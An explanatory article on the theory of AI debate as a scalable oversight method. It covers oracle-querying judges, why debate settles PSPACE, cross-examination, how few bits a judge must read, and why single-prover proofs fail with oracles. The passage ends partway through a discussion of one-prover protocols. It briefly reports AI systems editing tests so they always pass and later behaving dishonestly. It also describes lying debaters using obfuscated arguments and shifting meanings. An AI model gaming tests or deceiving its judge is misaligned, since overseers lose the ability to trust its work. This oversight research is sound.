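# What AI debate can certify when the judge can query a trusted oracle

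## What is a complexity-theoretic model of debate?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker but trusted judge decides which wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems whose work people can no longer check unaided. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In a complexity-theoretic model of debate, the debaters and the judge are all algorithms with fixed limits on time and memory, and the question is which claims the judge can settle correctly even when one debater lies as cleverly as possible.

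### The checking problem

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, motivate their model with the example of a language model that drafts a law or a legal contract. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, and whether it is right depends on how people would read it. Training the drafting model requires someone to label its drafts as good or bad. If a contract has 2,000 clauses and a lawyer needs ten minutes for each, one label takes more than 330 hours of the lawyer's time, and training requires many labels.

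Work can be hard to supervise for reasons other than its length. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, consider an AI agent that carries out a whole social science research project, which involves dozens of choices with several defensible options. The agent must also follow rules that the task doesn't state, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to tell from the finished paper that the agent had done this. Poor supervision during training can also affect how AI systems behave on other tasks. In slightly misconfigured training environments for programming, AI systems have edited the tests so that they always pass, and some of those systems later behaved dishonestly in tasks unrelated to code.

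Debate adds a second system that has an incentive to find the fault. In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues describe, both debaters see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. In the contract example, Alice says that the draft is sound. Bob replies that clause 212 lets the supplier raise prices without notice. Alice answers that clause 9 requires thirty days' notice for every price change, and Bob now loses unless he can show that clause 9 does not apply. The full case for or against the contract is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge has read only two clauses, because the debate follows a single path through the tree, chosen by two strong opponents.

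Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. The formal models replace the human judge with an algorithm, so one can prove that the honest side wins for a given kind of question and a given set of debate rules.

### P, NP and PSPACE

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time on an input of size *n* grows no faster than *n* to some fixed power. For example, even an inefficient method of alphabetizing books that compares every pair takes about 5,000 comparisons for 100 books and about 20,000 for 200. Trying every possible ordering would take too long well before 100 books. The class **P** contains the problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves, and theorists use it as a rough stand-in for "feasible".

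**NP** contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, however hard they are to find. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which may take an hour to solve but takes seconds to check. The completed grid is a short proof, or *witness*, that the puzzle has a solution. Nobody knows a comparably short proof of unsolvability that works for every unsolvable puzzle of arbitrary size. Similarly, someone who finds a course of events in which a contract lets the supplier keep the money and deliver nothing can describe it on a page, but there is no equally brief way to show that no such course of events exists.

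Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has publicly proved it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described the question as still open on December 3, 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP, algebraic relatives of P and NP, are different.

**PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Irving and colleagues give the example of perfect play in a game of limited length, such as Go with a cap on the number of turns. To find out whether the first player can force a win, a program can play out one sequence of moves, note the result, erase the sequence and try the next. The number of possible games is astronomical, but the program only has to remember one game and its place in the search. Quanta Magazine's *For Algorithms, a Little Memory Outweighs a Lot of Time* (2025) explains that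 theorists suspect PSPACE is much larger than P because an algorithm can reuse memory but not time. They had not proved this as of 2025, but they do know that P lies inside NP and NP inside PSPACE.

A filled-in Sudoku grid is quick to check. A winning strategy in Go must contain a reply to every move the opponent might make, so it is usually too long to write out in full, though playing one game against a strong opponent is easy. Debate also alternates moves and replies, and Irving and colleagues proved that it can settle every problem in PSPACE when the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge runs in polynomial time. They also warned that these results are only analogies, since nobody expects trainable systems to solve all of PSPACE.

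### Human judgement as an oracle

Sudoku and Go have exact rules, but no one could program rules for answering a question like "Does this clause do what the parties agreed?" A theory of algorithms can include such questions by using an *oracle*, a source of answers that an algorithm can query without seeing how they are produced. Formally, an oracle is a function that takes a string of some fixed length *l* and returns 0 or 1. An algorithm writes down a question of that length, the *oracle query*, and receives the answer in a single step, however much work it took to produce. There need not be any program that could reproduce the answer.

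Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgement this way because developers who train a system to follow human intent get feedback mainly by asking people questions, and they have no code for the people who answer. In the contract example, one query might contain clause 212, the definitions it relies on and a yes-or-no question about its effect. In the simplest version of the model, the same question always gets the same answer. Real lawyers disagree with each other, and the paper also has a second version in which each answer is probabilistic.

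The oracle can be a person or another source of data. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count search results, readings from a camera or sensor, and the outputs of API calls (requests from one program to another for data), as well as human judgement. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give human judgement and an external database such as the web as their two examples, and want a judge who can verify a system's output with very few lookups in the data. The same mathematics applies to all of these oracles because the proofs use only the fact that an oracle answers queries.

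The oracle also determines what "true" means in the model. Each claim has a procedure, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues write as *M*, that could settle it by brute force. For a language model, *M* is a set of instructions in ordinary language. For the contract, the instructions might be to go through the clauses one by one, ask the oracle whether each does what the parties agreed, and approve the contract if every answer is yes. The model defines a contract as sound exactly when this exhaustive review would approve it. A proof about debate therefore shows that the judge reaches the same verdict as the full review with a fraction of the work. The debate may still miss anything the review would miss.

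### The debate, formally

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a debate by two debaters *A* and *B* (Alice and Bob), a judge *V*, an oracle *O* and an input *x* that all of them share. Their paper, like most of this literature, uses "prover" for debater and "verifier" for judge. The debate runs for a set number of rounds, which may grow with the length of the input. In each round Alice computes a message from *x* and everything said so far, querying the oracle if she wishes, and Bob does the same. Everybody can read every message. A debater may also send an empty message, so the definition covers strict turn-taking. In symbols, Alice's message in round *i* is

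*a*ᵢ = *A*ᴼ(*x*, *a*₁, *b*₁, …, *a*ᵢ₋₁, *b*ᵢ₋₁),

where the raised O marks access to the oracle. After the last round the judge runs on *x* and the transcript of the debate, may put its own queries to the oracle, and outputs 1 if Alice's claim stands or 0 if it falls.

A protocol lays down how an honest Alice, an honest Bob and the judge behave. It is a good protocol if it meets two conditions, with thresholds *c* above one half and *s* below it:

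- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest Alice wins with probability at least *c*, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, Alice wins with probability at most *s*, whatever she does, as long as Bob is honest.

The honest debater has to win within the budget that the protocol sets, whatever strategy the dishonest debater uses, even one that takes unlimited computing time.

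A simple protocol for the contract meets both conditions. Alice claims that all 2,000 clauses pass. Bob either concedes or names one clause that he says fails. The judge asks the oracle about that clause and rules accordingly. If every clause passes, Bob loses whichever one he names. If some clause fails, an honest Bob finds and names it, and nothing Alice says can change the oracle's answer. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, *c* is 1 and *s* is 0, so the honest side always wins.

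When chance affects the outcome, the thresholds move closer together, and the standard remedy is to repeat the debate and take the majority verdict. If the honest side has a 60 percent chance of winning each debate, about 130 independent repetitions make the majority verdict roughly 99 percent reliable. Each repetition needs fresh oracle queries, so at one ten-minute query per debate, the repetitions take about 22 hours of a lawyer's time. This is far less than 330 hours but no longer negligible.

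Both conditions assume that one of the debaters is honest. If Alice submits a bad contract and Bob concedes, neither condition applies and the judge approves it. Chen and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness. They argue that relying on debate requires two systems with the right incentives and equal abilities, one of which tells the truth. Requiring equal abilities seems too strong for the definition above, under which the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But it is fair to require one truthful debater, because no theorem about the protocol guarantees that Bob will be honest, and training has to make him so.

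### What a debate costs, and who pays

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe each protocol by three numbers: the running time of the honest debaters, the running time of the judge, and the number of oracle queries the judge makes. In the simple contract protocol, Bob has to think about all 2,000 clauses and the judge makes one query. The judge's running time is needed because a protocol could easily keep the query count low by putting a very large question into a single query. "Is this entire contract sound?" would count as one query, but the judge has to write the query out, so its length adds to the judge's running time.

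Later results differ mainly in which of these resources they limit. The 2018 proposal limited the judge to polynomial time and left the debaters unlimited. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debaters also get only polynomial time, and the judge should need far less than that and ideally only a constant number of queries. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of the input and the transcript the judge has to read, because human time is usually among the most expensive resources.

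The model singles out the judge's queries because, in training, only those queries need a person to answer them. Developers train the two debaters by self-play, in which the systems debate each other repeatedly and adjust towards winning. In the 2023 paper, a debater that queries the oracle is predicting what a person would answer, based on what it learned in pre-training or in earlier debates. When the judge queries the oracle, a real person reads the question and answers it. Alice and Bob can therefore work through all 2,000 clauses using only computation, while the lawyer sees one. After training, the debate still runs but no person takes part, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw.

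This mapping introduces two assumptions that the theorems do not cover. The first is that self-play leads to the honest strategies. The theorems establish that those strategies exist and win, but Irving and colleagues only hope that training will find them and remain stable afterward. The second is that the debaters predict human answers very accurately on any query. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate the systems' abilities, and leave open whether an approximately correct picture of human judgement would be enough.

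They spell out the mapping for human raters only. Extending it to the other oracles on their list is an inference, though a fairly safe one. A debater that cites a search result can predict what the page contains or read it, and the judge can query the oracle by having a person or a trusted program open the page. Such a check may take seconds where a lawyer's opinion takes ten minutes, so a judge with the same time budget could make many more of them.

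## What can be certified if the debaters have unlimited computing power?

If both debaters can compute anything and never make a mistake, a polynomial-time judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues write this as DEBATE = PSPACE. The easiest proof starts from a type of logical formula that can be read as a two-player game.

### A formula as a game

A Boolean formula joins variables that are either true or false with AND, OR and NOT. A *quantified* Boolean formula also puts "there exists" (∃) or "for all" (∀) in front of each variable. For example, the formula

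∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z*: (*x* OR *y*) AND (*y* ≠ *z*)

means that there is a choice of *x* such that, whatever *y* is, some choice of *z* makes the part after the colon true.

Alice defends the formula and chooses the ∃ variables, while Bob attacks it and chooses the ∀ variables. They set the variables from left to right, and then the judge checks whether the formula is true for those values. Suppose Alice sets *x* to true, Bob sets *y* to true and Alice sets *z* to false. Then "*x* OR *y*" holds and *y* differs from *z*, so Alice wins. If Bob had set *y* to false, she could still have won by setting *z* to true. But if she had set *x* to false at the start, Bob could have won by setting *y* to false, because "*x* OR *y*" would then fail.

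The order of the variables matters too. In ∃*x* ∃*z* ∀*y*, Alice has to choose *z* before Bob chooses *y*. Bob wins by copying her value, which makes *y* and *z* equal, so the reordered formula is false.

Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true, because that is what the quantifiers mean. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations of values, but one game takes only 100 moves, after which the judge evaluates the formula once.

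### From formulas to all of PSPACE

The two-sentence proof in the 2018 paper uses the textbook theorem that every PSPACE problem translates into a quantified formula of polynomial size, and then has the debaters play the game the formula defines. The theorem's proof uses a halving trick, which Irving and colleagues illustrate with the problem of counting primes.

Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules make her divide her total between the two halves of the range, and she claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows there are only two from 8 to 15, so he challenges that half. Alice divides it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges 12–15, and Alice claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob challenges 14–15, and Alice has to claim that 14 or 15 is prime. She picks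 15, the judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. The judge has only added small numbers and tested one number for primality. Checking a claimed count of the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 rounds of halving instead of four.

Halving works for any computation with limited memory. Suppose that a program's complete state, meaning the contents of its memory and its place in the code, fits into *m* bits. The program then has at most 2ᵐ possible states. If it ever returns to an earlier state, it goes round in circles forever, so a program that answers "yes" does so within 2ᵐ steps. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Proofs, Games, and Alternation*, use this fact to build a game:

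1. Alice claims that the program gets from its starting state to its "yes" state in at most 2ᵐ steps.
2. She names the state it is in halfway through.
3. Bob challenges either the first half or the second.
4. They repeat this on the challenged half until only one step is left, and the judge checks that step against the program's rules.

If Alice's claim is true, she names the real halfway state and both halves are true, so it doesn't matter which one Bob challenges. If her claim is false, no halfway state can make both halves true, so Bob can always challenge a false one. A program with 100 bits of memory can run for about 10³⁰ steps, but the game lasts 100 rounds, and Alice's states take up about 10,000 bits of transcript. The game is also a quantified formula, with Alice's states as the ∃ variables and Bob's choices as the ∀ variables.

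This shows that debate can settle everything in PSPACE, and Barrington and Maciel also prove that it can settle nothing more. Given any debate of polynomial length, a program with polynomial memory can find out who wins under perfect play by trying all possible debates one at a time. Alice wins if at least one of her moves leads to a win for her when it is her turn, or if all of Bob's moves do when it is his.

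The mathematics dates from 1981, when Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved in *Alternation* that *alternating machines* solve exactly the PSPACE problems in polynomial time. These machines are imaginary computers that can follow many branches at once. In an "existential" state, the machine accepts if at least one branch accepts, and in a "universal" state it accepts only if every branch does. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, restates the theorem in terms of two players with unlimited computing power who argue before a polynomial-time referee, which is the debate model. In 2018, Irving and colleagues added the idea of training AI systems this way, with a person as the referee.

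### What a fixed number of rounds gives

In the halving game, the number of rounds grows with the size of the problem. If the rules instead set the same number of rounds for problems of every size, debate can settle only the problems on one level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of classes that starts at P and lies inside PSPACE. Irving and colleagues pair the levels with ways of training AI systems. In the table, *q* is the question and *H* is the judge's algorithm.

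| Moves | Alice wins if | Class | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H*(*q*) | P | Supervised learning, where the judge can answer the question unaided |
| 1 | ∃*x*: *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP | Reinforcement learning, where the judge can only check an answer |
| 2 | ∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P | Games with two moves |
| Polynomially many | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ …: *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

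Bob can also have the first move. In an example from Barrington and Maciel, the claim is that an electronic circuit is as small as possible for the function it computes. Bob presents a smaller circuit that he says computes the same function, and Alice replies with an input on which the two circuits give different outputs. The judge runs both circuits on that input. A very similar problem gave rise to the hierarchy. Fortnow (2005) recounts in *Beyond NP* that in 1972 Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer were studying logical formulas that have no shorter equivalent, and that neither the problem of recognizing such formulas nor its opposite seemed to belong to NP.

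More rounds presumably let the judge settle more questions, but no one has proved it. If P equals NP, every level of the polynomial hierarchy equals P, so a proof that even one extra round helps would also prove that P and NP differ, which would be a major breakthrough.

### Cross-examination

Alice can commit only to what she has room to write down, and some claims are about objects too large to write down. Suppose a short program describes a map with 2¹⁰⁰ regions by computing which regions share a border. Alice claims that the map can be colored with three colors so that no neighboring regions match. If Bob asks about a border, Alice names two different colors for the regions on either side. If he asks about more borders, she can choose each answer to fit her earlier ones. She may never contradict herself during the debate, even if no valid coloring exists.

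Cross-examination prevents this by questioning separate copies of Alice that cannot see each other's answers. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite 2020 work by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for the technique. Bob picks a border, one copy of Alice gives the color of the region on one side, and another copy gives the color on the other side. Each copy is told about only one region, so its answer can't depend on which border Bob picked. Alice has in effect committed to a complete coloring of 2¹⁰⁰ regions before the first question. If no valid coloring exists, hers must give the same color to both sides of some border, and Bob wins by picking that border. If a valid coloring does exist, an honest Alice's copies all answer from it, and Bob can't find a border with the same color on both sides.

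This raises the power of debate from PSPACE to **NEXP**, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have witnesses of up to exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. NEXP contains PSPACE. The coloring game extends to every problem in NEXP because one can write the witness and its check as a huge table in which each entry depends on a few neighboring ones. If Alice's claim is false, every such table has a faulty entry. Bob names one, and separate copies of Alice supply that entry and its neighbors.

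Bob has to know what the copies will answer. If Alice secretly picks one of many faulty colorings at random and gives it to all her copies, Bob may not know which border to choose. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) has an older theorem that also covers this case. It concerns games in which a player forgets earlier moves, each player may choose a strategy at random before the game, and the referee may toss coins. Feigenbaum reports that such games settle exactly the problems in NEXP if only the player defending the claim is forgetful. If only the challenger is forgetful, they settle the opposite problems, such as whether a map has no valid coloring. A player who remembers nothing between questions is in the same position as a series of separate copies, so it is reasonable to infer that the theorem also applies to copies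 of AI systems, though these papers do not discuss them.

In ordinary language, cross-examination also helps against ambiguity. Suppose Alice argues that a supplier "delivered" goods on Friday, so it met its deadline and the customer must pay. If Bob disputes the date, she says "delivered" means handed to the carrier, but if he disputes the payment, she says it means arrived at the customer's warehouse. A copy of Alice that hears only the question "What does 'delivered' mean here?" doesn't know which answer will help her, so Alice has to settle on one meaning in advance or risk a visible contradiction.

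### How few bits the judge must read

If the record of a computation is short enough to write down, the judge doesn't need copies of Alice, because the written record commits her just as firmly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to work out how little of a debate the judge has to read. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict whenever one debater is honest. The transcript can be any length. A "query" here means reading one bit, not asking an oracle a question.

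The basic result concerns circuits, which are networks of gates that each compute one bit from two others. If a circuit with *s* gates computes the function, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. To prove this, suppose Alice claims that the circuit outputs 0. She writes down the value of every gate. Bob either concedes or names a gate whose value he says doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and three more bits: Alice's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs. If these don't match the gate's rule, Bob wins.

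If Alice is right and honest, there is no faulty gate for Bob to name. If the circuit outputs 1, any record she writes that ends in 0 has a faulty gate Bob can name. If her record ends in 1, Bob wins by pointing at the output gate.

For a circuit with a million gates, log₂ *s* is about 20, so the judge reads about 23 bits of a million-bit record. A circuit with a billion gates needs about 33 bits, and one with a trillion gates about 43. This protocol doesn't need debaters with unlimited computing power, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume them. In the proof, an honest Alice only has to run the circuit and an honest Bob only has to check her work, so both do work proportional to the number of gates.

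A second protocol has the debaters trace a path from the output back to a single input, and the judge reads one bit for each layer of gates and one for the input. The judge reads fewer bits this way if the circuit has few layers. Eleven layers of AND gates are enough to check that all 2,000 clauses of the contract pass. Bob uses eleven bits to lead the judge to the clause he says fails, and the judge reads one more bit to see whether it does.

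For harder problems, the debaters can argue about the judge's own computation. They first hold an ordinary debate of polynomial length. The judge could decide it with a circuit of polynomial size, but would have to read the whole transcript. Instead, Alice writes down the value of every gate in the judge's circuit, and Bob names a faulty one. If the circuit has *nᶜ* gates for an input of *n* bits, the judge reads about *c* log₂ *n* + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this method to show that a judge can decide every problem in **PSPACE/poly** by reading O(log *n*) bits. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with an added advice string of polynomial length, which may depend on the length of the input but not on its content.

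The converse also holds, so PSPACE/poly is exactly the class of functions that a judge can settle by reading O(log *n*) bits. A judge who reads so few bits can reach only polynomially many places in the transcript, however the debate goes. The debaters can skip the rounds that the judge would never read, which makes the debate polynomially long. The advice string is then a polynomial-size table of what the judge reads next and decides in every case.

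The constant *c* matters in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that an input of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. That is roughly right if the judge's circuit is about as large as the input. Their formula gives about 43 queries if the circuit's size is the square of the input's, and about 63 if it is the cube.

They also prove that the judge can't manage with many fewer than 20 bits. A judge who reads ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2^ℓ positions, even if each bit determines where to look next. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge has to be able to reach all million positions, which takes at least 20 bits. A judge who can toss coins and may be wrong a third of the time still needs about 17.

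An older theorem seems to contradict this, but it counts only the bits the judge reads from the transcript and lets the judge read the whole input for free. According to Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor showed in 1995 that a judge who tosses coins can settle any PSPACE problem after reading a constant number of bits of the debate, however long it is. The theorem also requires the debaters to write in a special code that spreads every error over many places, so that a few random checks are likely to find it.

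None of these bounds includes the work of querying an oracle. The judge can check an AND gate because its rule is public, but no public rule determines what a lawyer would answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list queries about human values as an open problem. Their proof suggests an estimate, though this is an inference and not one of their theorems. Suppose some steps in Alice's record are oracle queries and Bob disputes one. The judge has to read the full question, put it to the oracle and compare the answer with Alice's. A 2,000-character question is about 16,000 bits, so the 20 bits needed to find it add little to the total.

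### Why the PSPACE result is only an analogy

Irving and colleagues don't expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE, but they take the theorem to mean that supervision need not limit what debate can achieve. In principle, the only limits would be the models' capacity and developers' ability to train them.

The halving game shows how much computation an honest debater may need under the theorem. For a program that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, Alice first names the state after 2⁹⁹ steps. If there is no shortcut, she has to run the program that far, which would take about 20,000 years on a computer that performs a billion billion steps per second. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras pointed out in 2023 that this requirement limits where the original framework applies, and designed doubly-efficient debate to remove the requirement.

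The theorem also depends on perfect play. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur who watches two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score, and the winner is probably the better player. But if the players make mistakes, the result of one game doesn't prove that the opening position was winning. Similarly, a true claim can lose a debate because Alice defends it badly.

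A false claim can also survive because Bob can't find the flaw. In the halving game, he may know that Alice's final answer is wrong without knowing which half of the computation contains the error. If only one half is false each round and he has to guess which, his chance of being right 100 times in a row is about one in 10³⁰. Alice can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate.

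## Why use two debaters instead of one prover?

A debate protects the judge from a lying Alice only if Bob is honest, so a method in which the judge questioned Alice alone and trusted nobody would be safer. Such a method exists for ordinary computations and works for every problem in PSPACE, but it fails when the computation includes queries to an oracle.

### A coin in place of Bob

In the halving game, Alice names the state of a program halfway through its run and Bob challenges one of the halves. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) studies a version without Bob, in which the judge tosses a coin to pick the half. A true claim always survives. If the claim is false, at least one half is false in every round, so in a game of 100 rounds the judge reaches a false final step with probability at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. This works with any oracle, but the judge might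 have to play about 10³⁰ games to catch one lie.

Some claims allow much better random questions. Suppose Alice says that two networks differ in their wiring, so that no relabeling of the points turns one into the other. The judge secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks Alice which one it was. She can always tell if the networks differ, but otherwise she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

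In an *interactive proof*, a single untrusted prover tries to convince a judge who runs in polynomial time and tosses coins. The judge must accept a true claim with probability above two thirds, and a false one with probability below one third whatever the prover does. **IP** is the class of problems that have such proofs. As Chang and colleagues recount, theorists long doubted that IP contained even the opposites of all NP problems, partly because Fortnow and Sipser had constructed an oracle for which it did not. Then Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed that IP contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, and Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE.

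### Testing a polynomial at a random point

The proof turns logic into arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "*x* AND *y*" becomes *xy*, and "*x* OR *y*" becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*. These expressions match the logical ones at 0 and 1, but they are also defined for other numbers. Alice and the judge calculate in a finite field, for example with the numbers from 0 to 100, keeping only the remainder after division by 101.

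Suppose Alice claims that "*x* OR *y*" is true for all four combinations of values, when it is true for only three. She is claiming that the four values of *x* + *y* − *xy* add up to 4.

1. The judge asks for the total over *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, as a formula in *x*. The correct formula is *x* + 1, which gives 1 and 2, so the grand total is 3. To defend a total of 4, Alice has to send a different formula, say 2*x* + 1, which gives 1 and 3.
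2. The judge picks a random number for *x*, say 37. Alice's formula gives 75 there, and the correct one gives 38. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so her lie is now wrong at almost every number the judge could have picked.
3. Alice must next defend the claim that the values at *x* = 37 add up to 75. She sends a formula in *y*, and the judge picks a random *y*, say 58.
4. The judge works out *x* + *y* − *xy* at (37, 58), which leaves a remainder of 70, and rejects unless Alice's last formula gives 70 too.

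Alice's lie goes undetected only if one of the two random numbers is the point where a false line crosses the true one. The probability of this is at most 2 in 101, and a larger field makes it negligible. With 100 variables, the judge handles 100 short formulas instead of 10³⁰ combinations. For PSPACE, "for all *y*" becomes the product of the values at 0 and 1, "there exists *y*" becomes the arithmetic version of OR, and extra steps keep the degrees of the polynomials low.

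### Why an oracle breaks the proof

In step 4 the judge evaluates the expression at (37, 58). If the formula contains an oracle query, the judge needs the oracle's answer at that point, but the oracle has none. Suppose *x* and *y* are the bits that pick one of four questions for a lawyer. The lawyer can answer all four, but no question corresponds to *x* = 37 and *y* = 58. A random oracle could return answers at such points, but they would almost certainly not lie on a common low-degree polynomial, so the argument about crossing lines would fail.

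In the two-debater proof, Alice and Bob assign each variable only 0 or 1, and the judge evaluates the formula once, querying the oracle only on strings of 0s and 1s. A theorem *relativizes* if it stays true when every party has access to the same arbitrary oracle, and DEBATE = PSPACE does. Russell and Sundaram (1993), in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, state this result for every oracle, with "By simulation" as the entire proof.

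They also found that debate falls short of PSPACE for almost every oracle if the judge may read only *nᵏ* bits of the transcript, for some fixed *k*. The answer may depend on an oracle question *n*²ᵏ bits long, and the judge can't read enough of the transcript to learn what the question is. So the older theorem that a judge can settle PSPACE problems by reading a constant number of transcript bits doesn't relativize.

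### When every answer matters

Chang and colleagues proved that for almost all oracles, IP is strictly smaller than PSPACE. Their hard problem is to decide whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd or even number of *n*-bit questions. A program with little memory can solve it by going through the questions one at a time and keeping track of a single bit.

There are about 10³⁰ questions of 100 bits. If the judge can ask a million of them, nearly every question is one the judge is extremely unlikely to ask. If the oracle's answer to one such question were flipped, the correct verdict would flip too, but Alice could send exactly the same messages, and the judge would notice the change only by asking that question. The judge's chance of giving each verdict is therefore almost the same in both cases, so the judge can't be reliably right in both.

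With two debaters, the judge needs one query. In each round, Alice says whether the count is odd or even in each half of the remaining range, and Bob challenges one half, as in the halving game. After 100 rounds, a single question is left, and the judge asks the oracle to answer it.

This example needs an exponential number of oracle answers, and an interactive proof has to withstand cheaters with unlimited computing power. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, rule out a single prover under much weaker requirements. An *argument* only has to prevent provers with limited resources from convincing the judge of false claims, and a *succinct* argument saves the judge work. ROM stands for "random oracle model", in which the oracle's answers are random but fixed. They prove that for any running time *t*, some computations of about *t* steps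 require the judge to make a number of oracle queries proportional to *t*, even with interaction and cryptography. They also prove that for some claims that a witness exists, Alice's messages must be about as long as the witness.

Suppose every clause in the 2,000-clause contract passes except number 212. Alice runs the honest procedure but pretends that the lawyer approved clause 212. Her messages are the same as for a perfect contract, so the judge can catch her only by asking the lawyer about clause 212, and a judge who checks 200 random clauses misses it nine times out of ten. Cryptography usually protects a judge by making cheating computationally infeasible, but this lie takes no more computing power than telling the truth. If the output depends on every oracle answer, the judge has to check them all, unless someone like Bob can point to the false one.

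### Irving's heuristic

In 2025 Irving, writing for the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, concluded from results like these that a theorem about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Human judgement is an oracle, and developers can't extend it to the points of a finite field. Irving also noted that the same pattern holds for NEXP. Without an oracle, two provers who can't communicate can prove any claim in NEXP to a judge, even if they collude. Chang and colleagues showed that this fails for almost all oracles, whereas cross-examination of two competing debaters still works.

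Irving calls the rule a heuristic and allows that someone may find a useful application that breaks it. He would welcome that, since methods that don't relativize are often stronger. The rule also applies only to human-like judges. If an ordinary program can do the checking, other techniques are available, such as the "self-proving" models of Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, which learn to give an interactive proof along with each answer. A theorem that relativizes may still be useless in practice, because the oracle represents the limits of human intuition, not those of the machines.

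The impossibility theorems concern random oracles, but people don't answer at random. A lawyer who approves one clause will probably approve a near-copy of it. So a single-prover protocol for human judgement may be possible, but it would have to exploit some structure in the oracle or the task.

### One prover and a robust computation

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able debaters, one of them truthful, and they look for structure of this kind. In their first setting, the computation is *ε-robust*, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers does not change its output. This is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity, the measure that Li and colleagues use. To defend a false claim, Alice must falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers, so random checks are likely to find a false one.

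Suppose a computation makes 10,000 oracle queries and its output changes only if at least 1 percent of the answers are false. One random check misses the false answers with probability 0.99, so the chance that 459 checks all miss is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 1 percent. The number of checks needed depends on the percentage of false answers, not the number of queries, so 459 would also be enough for a million queries. At ten minutes per query, the checks would take a lawyer about 76 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours to check all 10,000 queries.

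Random checks are not enough by themselves. Alice has to fix her list of answers before she learns which ones the judge will check, and the list has to lead to the output she claims. The simplest of Chen and colleagues' protocols uses cryptography for this:

1. Alice runs the computation, writes down every query and answer, and sends the judge a short hash of the list. The hash commits her to the list.
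2. She proves that she knows a list that matches the hash and leads to the claimed output. A program that reads its answers from a list makes no oracle queries, so Alice can use a standard protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992.
3. The judge picks 2/ε random positions. Alice reveals those entries and proves that they match the hash.
4. The judge puts the same queries to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

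A list with too many false answers passes the checks with probability at most 1/*e*², or about 14 percent, and repeating the protocol lowers this figure.

A cheater with unlimited computing power could find two lists with the same hash, so Chen and colleagues also give protocols without cryptography. These rely on *proofs of proximity*, in which the judge reads a few entries of a long list and probably rejects if the list is far from every acceptable one. If Alice's claim is false, robustness ensures that the true list of queries and answers is far from acceptable. The judge doesn't have the true list, so it must ask Alice for entries. For each entry, the judge checks the answer with the oracle, and Alice gives a second interactive proof that the program makes that query at that point.

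The second check is harder if the queries are *adaptive*, meaning that later queries depend on earlier answers. For example, the program might query whether clause 9 is a notice requirement and, only if the answer is yes, query whether it applies to clause 212. To confirm that the program makes the second query, the judge needs the answer to the first. Chen and colleagues sort the queries into levels and run one proof of proximity per level, working backwards from the last. The first-level queries depend only on the input, so an ordinary interactive proof can check them.

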